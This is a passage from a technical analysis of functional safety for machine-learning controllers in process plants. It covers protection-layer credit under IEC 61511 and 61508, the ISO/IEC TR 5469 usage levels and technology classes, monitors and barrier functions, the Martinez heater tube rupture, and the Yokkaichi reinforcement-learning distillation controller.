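A learned controller could also make the shutdown delay too long. Designers base the delay on the time between a loss of flow and a tube bursting, which depends on how hot the tubes are when flow is lost. A controller that saves money by running the tubes closer to their temperature limit shortens that time, so designers need to calculate the delay from the hottest condition the controller can reach.

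### A learned minimum-fire function

The function that cuts the heater to minimum fire could itself be learned, with a conventional controller on the flow loop. A network might recognise a failing pump from small changes in several measurements and reduce the fire before the flow falls far. None of the clauses on BPCS layers mentions artificial intelligence. The 2003 edition excludes it from programmable controllers that engineers select for SIL 2 safety functions on the basis of past use, but this exclusion does not cover the BPCS.

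The function would still have to qualify as a protection layer. Kenexis lists the usual criteria, including a design specific to the hazard, independence, testing, auditable records, security against tampering and control over changes. A network trained only to reduce firing when flow is low might satisfy them. A general heater optimiser that usually reduces firing when flow is low would not, because nobody designed it to stop this event.

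If a single network runs both the flow loop and the minimum-fire function, the credit no longer applies. A wrong estimate of the heater's state may cause the network both to cut the flow and to fail to cut the fire. The two functions could share this failure even if they used separate transmitters, cards and valves.

The fault tree formula shows the same effect when a pump failure starts the sequence and one network provides two layers, raising the alarm and commanding minimum fire. Suppose again that each layer fails on one demand in ten, but that errors in the shared network now account for half of those failures. The combined risk reduction factor is then 19, instead of the 100 that independent layers would give. This supports the stricter view of sharing, because a shared processor is harmless if it rarely fails, but a shared network may be the least reliable part of both layers.

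The table gives the results for sequences that a flow-loop failure starts. Minimum fire has its own transmitter in every row that credits it.

| Flow loop | Minimum fire | Flow-loop failures a year | Credit for minimum fire | Required failure probability of the shutdown function | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 0.1 | None | 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| Conventional | Conventional | 0.1 | 10 | 10⁻³ | 2 |
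| Learned | Conventional | 0.1 | 10 | 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Learned | Conventional | 1 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| Conventional | Learned, with adequate tests | 0.1 | 10 | 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Learned | The same network | 0.1 | None | 10⁻⁴ | 3 |

### Whether tests could justify a factor of ten

A factor of 10 means that the function fails on no more than one demand in ten. This is a modest claim, and the number of tests it needs is small. If the true failure probability were 0.1, n successes in a row would have a probability of 0.9ⁿ. For the same 95% confidence as with the pressure vessel:

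0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29

Showing a risk reduction factor of 10 with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure, or 46 trials if one fails. A factor of 100 would take 299 trials without a failure. Running 29 trials looks easy compared with the 300,000 hours of operation needed to support a claimed dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

But the whole layer must achieve the factor, and the network is only one part of that layer. Bridges and colleagues include in the layer everything that could stop it working, such as isolation valves, bypasses and human error. They cite company studies in which pressure relief valves failed on 0.001 to 0.02 of demands, while the block valves beside them, which staff should have kept open, were closed 0.01 to 0.04 of the time. If the heater's transmitter, burner valve and bypass switch together fail on 0.05 of demands, the network can fail on only about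 another 0.05, and the number of clean trials needed rises to 59.

The trials also have to differ from one another. Repeating one low-flow test 29 times checks the valve 29 times but checks a network with fixed weights only once. Engineers would have to draw trials from the conditions in which low flow could occur, such as start-up, partial load, a slow leak and a sudden pump failure, in roughly the proportions they expect in service.

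Realistic trials are difficult on a working heater. Technicians can test a conventional low-flow function by feeding a false low reading into its input, since the logic uses only that number. A network might also use the pressures and temperatures, which would still be normal during the test. It could reject the false reading as a transmitter fault, or reduce the fire for a reason that would not apply in a real loss of flow. A simulator can supply consistent readings, but the doubts about simulators raised for the pressure vessel apply here too. Real demands are the best evidence, but they are rare. At 0.1 demands per heater a year, 50 identical heaters would take almost six years to provide 29, and retraining the network during that time would restart the count.

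Tests on a good simulator, with some trials on the real heater, could justify a risk reduction factor of 10 for a narrow, fixed network, but could not easily justify it for one that keeps learning. Even with excellent results, the credit could not exceed 10 unless the function were developed to IEC 61511. A conventional rule that cuts the burner when the flow falls below a set value can receive the same credit with far less work, so there is little reason to train a network for this function.

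Whichever design engineers choose, they have to look after the layer once they have credited it. In late 2025 the International Society of Automation (ISA) published ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, a voluntary US standard for instrumented layers with a risk reduction factor of 10 or less, which ISA notes are what IEC 61511 calls BPCS protection layers. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, the standard sets requirements for identifying these layers, testing them, controlling changes and managing bypasses. A company following the standard would have to assess a credited network's retrained weights as a change to a protection layer rather than as an ordinary tuning adjustment.

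### One transmitter for control and shutdown

The shutdown function may share equipment with the flow loop, and three parts of the 2003 edition govern this sharing. Clause 9.5 requires engineers to assess common cause failures among the protection layers and between those layers and the BPCS. These failures must be sufficiently unlikely compared with the integrity the layers need. Clause 11.2.4 requires a BPCS that does not conform to the standard to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety-related system. A note permits the BPCS to use the safety-related system's devices if BPCS failures cannot compromise the safety functions.

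Under clause 11.2.10, engineers may not use a safety function's device for ordinary control if the device's failure would cause a demand on that function, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

The shared pressure sensor on the vessel was such a device. Suppose the heater's flow loop and shutdown function share a transmitter whose reading sticks slightly above the desired flow. The controller keeps closing the liquid valve until almost nothing flows through the tubes, while the shutdown function receives the same normal-looking reading and leaves the fuel on.

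The two failures always occur together, so multiplying the demand rate by the shutdown function's failure probability would give the wrong answer. Unless another layer acts, bursts occur as often as the transmitter sticks in this way. If that happens once in 100 years, bursts are 1,000 times as frequent as the company tolerates. To meet the target, the transmitter could stick this way no more than 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which is near the strict end of SIL 4.

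A second transmitter removes this fault but not every common cause. Kenexis points out that two transmitters with separate connections to the pipe can still plug together, because the same liquid flows past both. If 2% of the once-in-100-years failures affected both transmitters, bursts from this cause would still be 20 times as frequent as the target. Clause 9.5 therefore calls for engineers to consider diversity as well as physical separation. A shutdown function that also measured the temperature of the tube metal would not depend on the flow reading alone.

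The shutdown function also needs its own fuel isolation valve. If it and minimum fire both act on the burner's control valve, a valve that sticks open defeats both. Even with a separate valve, several burner trips may not count as separate layers of protection. *Are Burner management systems and SIL Determination an explosive mixture?* (Woodford-Phillips and Beedle) observes that such trips tend to close the same isolation valves, so strict rules of independence may allow credit for only one.

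A learned controller makes accidental sharing more likely. Its designers may want to give it every available measurement, including those from the shutdown function's sensors. A one-way data link would allow this without giving the network access to the safety logic, but it would not establish compliance with clause 11.2.10, because a stuck safety sensor could still lead the network to reduce the flow. An engineer can trace which sensor drives which valve on a conventional control diagram, whereas any input to a 50-input network might affect the liquid valve under some conditions. The simplest solution is to leave the shutdown function's sensors out of the network's inputs. Otherwise the engineers need to show what the network does when each shared sensor sticks high, sticks low or drifts.

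### A working flow meter in the wrong place

Two systems can also both rely on misleading measurements when every instrument works. *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how a heater tube burst at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. During start-up in November 2023, a manual valve that should have been closed was open, and much of the diesel in the heater's supply line flowed through it and bypassed the heater. The flow meter for the automatic shutdown was upstream of this valve. It correctly measured an adequate flow at that point, so the shutdown never acted.

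Operators saw the tube temperatures rise and increased the diesel flow to cool the tubes, but the extra diesel bypassed the heater too. Two of the four lit burners had covers on their air intakes, so unburnt fuel travelled upwards and ignited near the upper tubes, heating them further. The metal reached 1,710 °F (about 930 °C), against a design temperature of 1,120 °F (about 600 °C), and a tube burst. The fire gave a worker beside the heater third-degree burns over more than 80% of his body and caused about $350 million of damage.

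A second flow meter at the same point would have given the same reading as the first, and a minimum-fire function that used it would not have acted. The control system also had the tube temperatures, which were better evidence and set off alarms about 50 minutes before the burst. The alarms prompted operators to troubleshoot, but no limit on tube metal temperature required them to shut the heater down. A learned controller might have detected that high flow was inconsistent with hot tubes, but it might equally have increased the flow, as the operators did.

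Marathon, the plant's owner, had encountered the problem in 2018, when a bypass downstream of a flow meter defeated the low-flow shutdown of a heater at its Detroit refinery. The company then had its refineries search for similar bypasses. The Martinez survey covered 41 heaters and found bypasses on 14, but missed this one. A hazard analysis in 2022 considered the valve being open, but the team assumed the extra flow would go towards the heater. CSB recommended that Marathon set requirements for heaters whose pipes branch after the flow meter, such as position indicators and interlocks on the branch valves to prove that the flow reaches the tubes.

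## How the newer AI standards classify a learned controller

The rules on control failures and protection layers treat learned and conventional controllers alike. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, which does distinguish them. This guidance, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, grades an AI component by its influence on a safety function and by how well engineers can verify it. It can classify the vessel's learned controller less favourably than IEC 61508 does.

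TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, which fairly describes the vessel and its trip. Most of the text, however, concerns AI used inside a safety function or to develop one.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage level depends on where the AI is and what it can affect. The examples in the last column apply the definitions to the vessel.

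| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to trip the heater |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, where it cannot make decisions automatically | A network looks for faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 | Only in the development of the safety-related system, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the trip's logic |
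| B2 | Only in the development of the safety-related system, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests tests for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control | A network writes energy reports from a copy of the plant's data |

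The technology class depends on the methods available for verification. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. They decide which properties the data, training and outputs should have, find methods that address each property, and set criteria for accepting the results. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known.

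A single component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may belong to class I, while the trained network is more likely to fall in class II or III. Some learned elements can still belong to class I. If an algorithm chose the few numerical settings of a conventional pressure controller, an engineer could check them with ordinary control theory before locking them, but could not check the thousands of weights in a network that way.

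TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table, which simplifies to this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C, with learning only during development | Risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Those concepts plus additional methods for AI | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| D, with learning in service possible | Risk reduction concepts of existing standards | The same | The same |

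A flowchart accompanies the table. An engineer working from the written definitions would ask whether the AI is inside the safety function, whether it is used only to develop that function, and, if neither, whether it can affect the function. The engineer would determine the class separately.

In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, Steimers and Bömer criticise the classification in a draft of TR 5469. They object that the class depends only on compliance with present or future standards and not on any feature of the technology. TR 5469 was written because those standards did not cover AI, so defining the class this way is close to circular. They add that the usage level ignores the actual risk of the whole system. A network that runs a kettle could therefore receive the same grade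 as one that runs the pressure vessel.

The boundary between classes II and III is also unsettled. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) says that it is an open question how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the additional methods for a given network are good enough for class II.

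### The learned pressure controller at level C or level D

The vessel's controller is not part of the trip, and nobody uses it to develop the trip, so levels A and B do not apply. Giving it its own sensor, computer and power supply would not put it in level D, because TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Separate hardware stops the network from corrupting the trip's data or delaying its logic, but the network can still overheat the liquid, which affects the trip through the pressure in the vessel.

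Level D is harder to justify. It requires behaviour control as well as segregation, and once the hardware is separate, the main influence left to control is the one through the vessel. The case for level D is that a trip that acts correctly every month has arguably suffered no impact, and that TR 5469 illustrates the level with a sandbox or hypervisor, which isolates programs on one computer but does not limit demands. This reading overlooks the requirement for behaviour control and is hard to reconcile with the example under level C.

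Designers could try to control that influence by limiting the heater's power to what the vent can always handle, and by designing the trip for demands so frequent that its required failure rate no longer depends on the controller, as the earlier calculation showed. But a vent valve that opens every day still wears faster than one that opens once a year, and its own failure rate may rise. The designers would therefore have to set a maximum number of valve operations and take the network out of service when the valve reached it. The controller belongs in level C unless all these measures are in place, in which case level D is defensible.

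*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) is less strict. Its AI system advises operators who transfer compressed hydrogen from shore to ship. After a leak, one model estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. The operators can then act before the hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit of 4% in air, when a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically.

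Flehmig and colleagues assign this system to level D because it is independent of the shutdown function, even though both receive the same sensor readings. But the system is meant to help operators avoid shutdowns. If it works, it lowers the demand rate on the shutdown function, though a falsely reassuring forecast could raise that rate by delaying the operators. Level C seems the better fit, based on the example in TR 5469.

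The label would matter little if engineers designed the shutdown without relying on the forecasts. But if they accepted a less reliable shutdown because they assumed that operators acting on the forecasts would prevent nine shutdowns in ten, they would be relying on the AI system for risk reduction, and one hydrogen sensor stuck at a low reading could defeat both the forecast and the shutdown.

### Class III technology at level C

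If the pressure controller belongs in level C and its network in class III, TR 5469's table lists no recognised method. At level C, TR 5469 also allows the network to learn only during development. IEC 61508 Part 1 has neither restriction, because none of its four conditions for a control system not designated as safety-related depends on the technology.

Formally, the two do not conflict. The table's title describes it as an example, and *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) notes that TR 5469 is only informative, whereas Part 1 of IEC 61508 is binding.

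The two documents also address different needs. The class III entry means that there is no known way to achieve sufficient risk reduction with such technology, and a note on level C mentions AI that provides additional risk reduction. The trip has to provide risk reduction but an undesignated controller does not, so the lack of a method for trusting the network is not in itself an objection to using it for control.

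Another passage in TR 5469 supports this interpretation. Where AI decisions are too complex for a supervisory function to check, or a system learns new behaviours in service, TR 5469 suggests adding a second safety system for the critical controls, and associates this arrangement with levels C and D. That advice would make little sense if the table excluded every network that engineers cannot verify. The treatment of learning in service is also inconsistent. The table's footnote allows only offline learning at levels A to C, while the text on automation merely advises engineers to consider adaptive systems very carefully before using them at those levels.

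In practice, the controller's class need not matter. If engineers design the vessel's protection for the worst sequence of heater commands, as suggested earlier, the analysis does not depend on what the network has learned.

The table compares five versions of the pressure controller. IEC 61508 Part 1 would allow all five to be treated as control systems not designated as safety-related if they met its four conditions.

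| Pressure controller | Usage level | Class | Position under TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller with learned settings that engineers have checked | C | I | Existing concepts apply |
| Fixed network with adequate additional methods | C | II | Additional methods needed |
| Fixed network without adequate methods | C | III | No known methods |
| Network that keeps learning in service | C | II or III | Outside the table, which allows only offline learning |
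| Any network with controlled behaviour and a trip designed for the worst case | Arguably D | Any | Existing concepts apply, and learning in service is possible |

An operator or insurer could still write TR 5469 into a contract and interpret the table literally. A designer with a class III network would then have to argue for level D, replace the network with a simpler model, or show that surrounding conventional software keeps the network's behaviour within known limits.

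### Limiters, monitors and backup controllers

TR 5469 describes several ways to surround a learned component with other functions. A limiter replaces any command outside a permitted range. A monitor detects signs of failure and switches to a backup, which may be a conventional controller or a simple action such as turning off the power. Designers can also run several learned components and combine their outputs by voting. Myklebust and colleagues show these as parts of one architecture, in which the learned function's output passes through voting and limiting logic to a switch, while a supervisory component compares the outputs with a safe domain.

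For the vessel, a conventional pressure controller makes a natural backup, and many plants that install a learned controller will already have one. If the backup also fails to hold the pressure, turning off the heater is safe.

A monitor can check the network's inputs, its outputs or its internal state. Input monitoring is meant to detect conditions that the training data did not cover. Checking each input against its normal range is rarely enough, because the vessel's pressure and liquid level might both be normal even though that combination never occurred in training. More elaborate anomaly detectors can catch some of these cases, but the network can also be wrong in familiar conditions, where there is nothing unusual for an input monitor to detect.

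Internal signals, such as the network's stated confidence, have a similar weakness. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Flehmig and colleagues instead combine an input guard that checks the format, range and integrity of the data, a separate component that monitors the models, and a human operator who can override the result. A fault in these checks may trigger unnecessary action, but it does not affect the independent shutdown.

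Monitoring the output, or preferably its effect on the equipment, suits the vessel because the hazard is easy to measure. The monitor needs its own pressure sensor and a rule for taking control in time, but not an explanation of why the network produced a bad heater setting.

The monitor may also use AI, but designers then have to justify its independence from the main network. If they trained both on the same records, the same rare conditions may be missing from the training of each.

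### What the monitor must detect, and how fast

Suppose the trip acts at 10 bar and the designers want the monitor to take over early enough to prevent a demand. At full power the heater can raise the pressure by 0.05 bar per second. The monitor needs up to four seconds to read its sensor, decide and cut the power. Heat stored in the heating element can then raise the pressure by another 0.8 bar.

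highest switching pressure = 10 − (0.05 × 4) − 0.8 = 9.0 bar

A monitor that waited until 9.5 bar would act too late even if it cut the power instantly, because the stored heat could still raise the pressure to 10.3 bar. Cutting the power is enough only if the element is not already too hot. For this reason, TR 5469 does not recommend limiting a command based only on the current input when the equipment responds slowly.

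TR 5469 points to barrier functions as a more rigorous approach. These are mathematical conditions that define a set of states from which a known control action can always keep the equipment out of danger. For the vessel, the condition is roughly:

current pressure + greatest rise during the reaction time + rise from stored heat < trip pressure

The monitor evaluates this condition continuously and switches to the backup before the condition is violated. The last two terms must be calculated for the worst commands the network could send during the reaction time. The monitor can let the network continue to a higher pressure when the element is cool than when it is hot. Changing the liquid or sensor would require a new calculation.

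Reaction time also determines how useful the learned controller can be. At 20 seconds, the highest switching pressure falls to 8.2 bar. If the vessel runs most efficiently at 8.5 bar, the monitor will keep taking control from the network during normal operation. TR 5469 likewise notes that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter and brings no benefit.

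An operator could not replace this monitor. At full power the pressure rises from 8 to 9 bar in 20 seconds, which is hardly enough time to notice an alarm and work out the cause. TR 5469 also cautions that human oversight can add risk, for example when a driver takes over from a cautious automated car without realising there is black ice on the road.

The monitor should watch for more than high pressure. A crashed computer may leave its last heater command in place, so the monitor should check that new commands keep arriving. It should also count the pressure swings that can fatigue the steel. If the liquid could become toxic at normal pressure, the monitor would also need to measure temperature or composition. TR 5469 advises developers to consider which faults a monitor detects, how those faults appear in operation, how well the monitor performs compared with others, and which interventions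 can prevent the hazard.

The trip needs its own timing calculation, which uses the vessel's pressure limit instead of 10 bar and allows for the vent. Having the monitor does not make it acceptable for the trip to act too slowly.

### A monitor that carries the full SIL

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains how a monitor can free a learned component from safety requirements. The method starts from a hazard analysis that has assigned a SIL to a function containing machine learning. The designers add a separate monitor that detects dangerous situations and either stops the learned component or substitutes a safe output. They then identify and remove single causes that could disable both parts, and ways a failure of one could spread to the other. If the two are sufficiently independent, the designers can treat the learned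 component as non-safety-related, provided that they develop the monitor to the SIL originally assigned to the learned component.

The reasoning is that the requirement applies to the outcome, so if the monitor can prevent the hazardous event with the required reliability whatever the learned component does, the component affects only how well the equipment runs. The vessel's trip, which carries the whole SIL, is such a monitor.

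Morikawa and Matsubara compare this design with four others, including redundant learned components and reliance on a record of past use. They score each design from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining, where lower is better. The design with a monitor totals 7, and the one with three redundant components totals 11. Relying on a record of past use totals only 5, but it gets the worst score for retraining because it doesn't allow any. With a monitor, the designers need only repeat the integration test after retraining. The scores are Morikawa and Matsubara's own rough judgements, though they agree with the vessel calculations on how much work retraining creates.

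The approach works only if the monitor can detect the danger by itself. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest checking the learned component's output or feedback from the actuator. Neither would be enough on the vessel, because full heater power is correct during warm-up and dangerous at 9.5 bar, so the monitor has to measure the pressure. Pressure is easy to measure, but if a learned component estimates the distance to a person, a monitor that receives only the estimate cannot check it. The monitor needs its own means of detecting people, developed to the full SIL, and detecting people may be the problem that led the designers to use machine learning.

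Designers may also want a monitor in the control system to reduce demands on the trip. The monitor should then get only modest credit unless they develop it as a safety function. Suppose the network loses control of the pressure once a month, and the designers credit the monitor and its backup with the process industry's maximum factor of ten. The trip would still receive 1.2 demands a year, just enough to keep it in high-demand mode. If the designers developed the monitor and backup to SIL 1 and showed a failure probability of 0.02, the trip would receive 0.24 demands a year. The monitor would need to be independent of both the network and the trip, which would require a third pressure sensor.

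### The third edition of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The technology classes are about to enter IEC 61508 itself. The scope of IEC's 2025 voting draft of Part 1 covers class I software, and class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. It has no provision for class III software, although a note allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class. The scope does not mention usage levels.

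This would be a substantial change for AI inside a safety function, which the 2010 edition, as Lundteigen reads it, does not permit. It should not affect an undesignated controller, because the draft covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions and such a controller carries out none. The limits on class therefore apply to the trip. IEC's 2026 list of changes to Part 1 likewise describes the new AI material as clarifying the scope, but whether the controller is affected will depend on the final wording of clause 7.5.2.

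The changes to Part 3, on software, are more likely to affect people who develop the trip. IEC lists new requirements for the offline tools that engineers use to produce safety software, and for regression testing, which checks that a modification has not broken something that worked before. A company that used an AI tool to write the trip's logic would need to look closely at the tool requirements, even if the controller beside it contained no AI.

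The third edition is not yet in force. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on the same day in November 2026. Publication dates in standards catalogues can be forecasts. One entry for the 2025 draft listed 7 September 2026, more than two months before the vote closed. The 61508 Association's estimate of early 2027 is more plausible.

TS 22440 is further behind. The comment period on Part 3, which gives application examples, closed on 10 April 2026, according to the IEC's catalogue entry for the project, *Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears first, engineers will have a rule that admits class II software but not the document that completes that rule.

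Unlike TR 5469, the specification will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 of the specification covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. It could therefore add requirements for the vessel's trip, for example on how engineers estimate demands from a learned controller. But the notice also says engineers are to use the specification together with the applicable functional safety standards, so IEC 61508 would presumably still determine whether the controller itself needs designation.

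The specification may have more effect on learned functions that receive a small safety credit. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, notes that some people oppose strong regulation of risk reduction below SIL 1. The post nevertheless favours asking AI developers how they manage requirements and configurations, and asking for solid proof that their concept is valid. It describes this as the direction of the TS 22440 group. Such requirements could apply to the fired heater's learned minimum-fire function, which has a credit of ten, but not to a pressure controller for which nobody claims any risk reduction.

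## A chemical plant controlled by reinforcement learning

Since January 2022, a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, with the plant's existing interlocks and shutdown equipment as backup. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology created the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR's synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Most of the published evidence comes from these companies, which have an interest in the controller's success.

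### Two valves and a liquid level

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat and steam supply the energy. The liquid level has to stay steady to protect product quality, and using more waste heat and less steam saves money. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature upsets this balance. Neither conventional control loops nor advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how a process will respond, could handle these disturbances. Operators therefore adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report from the company's 2026 user conference.

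The controller sets the valves directly instead of passing targets to a conventional loop. Its inputs include the feed rate, temperatures and the amount of product, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The publication describes the system at an early stage.

The companies introduced the controller in steps:

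1. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and FKDPP learned by trying out valve settings on it.
2. Engineers ran the trained model on records from the plant, including periods when problems had occurred, and then on live data. They asked whether its output was stable and whether veteran operators agreed with it. If they could not explain its behaviour, they went back to training.
3. For six months operators reviewed the model's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
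4. The model took direct control for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

The third step gave better evidence than old records could, because the column responded to the model's own choices, though only to those that operators had accepted. The companies have not published the number and type of suggestions that operators rejected, which would show what the model might have done without the operators' review. They have not published the reward function either, although Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped to develop FKDPP, says in Yokogawa (2023) that designing this function is the key to reinforcement learning. A reward that gave too much weight to saving steam could train a controller to allow large swings in the level.

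During the 35 days (840 hours), nobody had to take over and all the product met its specification. The companies kept the controller in use after a maintenance shutdown and formally adopted it in March 2023. They reported that it ran stably while air temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year, and that it cut the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level by 40%. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the controller works within 5% of the target level and that they hope to reach 2%. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Staff also want to use FKDPP in the polymerisation plant downstream, but the published accounts do not show that they have done so.

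### What stood behind the controller

Yokogawa (2022) states that existing interlocks and other safety functions protected the plant during the trial, and that the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura told the conference. The model worked through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's plant control system, which has its own interlocks and operates alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. Rules limited the model's output, and operators could switch the model off.

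IEC 61508 permits this arrangement, but the published accounts do not show whether it met the standard's conditions. In the process industry, an interlock inside CENTUM VP could be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, whereas a separate safety function could have a SIL. The companies do not say which kind of interlock protected the column against each hazardous event, what SIL any of them had, or whether the controller and an interlock shared a level transmitter.

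The operators' power to stop the AI deserves little credit as protection. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a member of the plant's staff to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had never considered. Nothing went wrong, but an operator who has to phone someone first would respond too slowly to many hazards. Switching the AI off also returns the two valves to manual control, since conventional automation had failed on this task, and the operators who take over will have had less and less practice. ENEOS Materials cites the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for automating, so fewer people will have the skill to control the valves manually.

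The companies' statements do not include the number of times the interlocks and the shutdown system acted before and after the change, which would be the most useful of the missing figures. They also omit the number of alarms and how often operators have stopped the AI since 2022.

### What 840 hours can show

No manual takeover is not quite the same as no dangerous failure, but suppose that there was none in the 840 hours. The method used for the pressure vessel then gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

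3 ÷ 840 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, or about 31 a year

The trial therefore cannot rule out a controller that fails dangerously every 12 days. It provides less than 0.3% of the 300,000 hours needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and all of those hours came from one winter. The trial was much more informative about whether the model could do the operators' routine work, because the model replaced about 3,400 rounds of manual adjustment.

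The longer record, four years of continuous running, would be about 35,000 hours. With no dangerous failures in that time, the bound would fall to 0.75 a year. That would be low enough to keep a safety function in low-demand mode, but it is still between eight and nine times the lowest rate that engineers may claim for an undesignated control system.

Even 0.75 a year is optimistic, because the column did not run during shutdowns and Sakura's statement covers only problems related to the model. The claimed rate for a control system also has to include faulty sensors, computers and connections. The hours may also come from more than one version. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the trial. If the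 later report is right, the 840 hours do not count towards the current version.

### Running closer to the trip

A controller can also place demands on a safety function without failing. Many processes are most profitable near a limit, but operators stay well away from it because their control is imprecise. In its 2022 statement, Yokogawa describes how advanced process control reduces variation and so allows a plant to run closer to its performance limits. An optimising controller that works as intended may therefore use up the margin that used to prevent trips.

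Suppose that the pressure vessel becomes more efficient as its pressure rises, and that its trip acts at 10 bar. If the pressure varies at random around an average, following a normal distribution, then a standard result called Rice's formula gives the frequency with which it reaches the trip point:

demands per year ≈ N × e^(−d² ÷ 2s²)

Here N is the number of times a year that the pressure rises through its average, d is the distance from the average to the trip point, and s is the standard deviation of the pressure. Let N be 8,760, or once an hour. Operators hold the pressure at an average of 8 bar with s at 0.4 bar, and the learned controller halves s to 0.2 bar.

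Suppose that once every two years, in addition to this ordinary variation, a sudden event such as a blocked outlet adds 1.3 bar before any controller can respond.

| Control | Average pressure | Demands a year from ordinary variation | Demands a year from sudden disturbances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 8.0 bar | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.053 |
| Learned controller | 8.0 bar | Almost none | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
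| Learned controller | 8.5 bar | Almost none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Learned controller | 9.0 bar | 0.033 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Learned controller | 9.2 bar | 2.9 | 0.50 | 3.4 |

At the operators' pressure, the steadier controller almost eliminates demands on the trip. At 9.2 bar the same controller, with no fault, causes about 65 times as many demands as the operators did and puts the trip in high-demand mode. At 9.0 bar, the variation and the margin are both halved, so demands from ordinary variation are unchanged, and an engineer who looked only at normal operating data would see no added risk. But total demands are more than nine times higher, because sudden disturbances are as large as before and there is only half the margin to absorb them.

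The case for the learned controller is that steadier control reduces demands, and the first two rows support it. Automation also removes opportunities for human error. The Yokkaichi operators, who made an adjustment every 15 minutes, had about 35,000 such opportunities a year. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks developed another system in the Japanese government's summary. Its stated aim is to bring alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible, but the summary reports no alarm counts.

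The evidence from Yokkaichi weakly supports the optimistic view. The controller keeps the level close to a fixed target and saves steam by using waste heat, and nothing published suggests that it runs the column nearer to a trip. But nobody outside the companies can check this without the trip settings or the number of trips.

Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, warn that pushing an optimisation target to the limit may make operation less stable, and suggest restricting the range of the AI's output. On the vessel, the designers would do better to cap the average pressure than to restrict heater power alone, since modest power can hold the pressure at 9.2 bar indefinitely. A cap of 8.5 bar would keep some of the efficiency gain, with a demand rate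 close to that under the operators' control.

### How Japan's guidelines grade the controller

The guidelines come from the ministries and agency responsible for industry, fire safety and labour. They are not binding, since the Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent the second edition to prefectures and fire departments as advice (covering notice, 2021). They are also not independent of the Yokkaichi project, because the Yokogawa and JSR managers who started the project had worked together on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

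They distinguish two kinds of protection around a learned component. The first, an external safety mechanism, corresponds to the limiters and monitors in TR 5469. The second, an independent safety-related system such as an interlock, does the same job as the vessel's trip.

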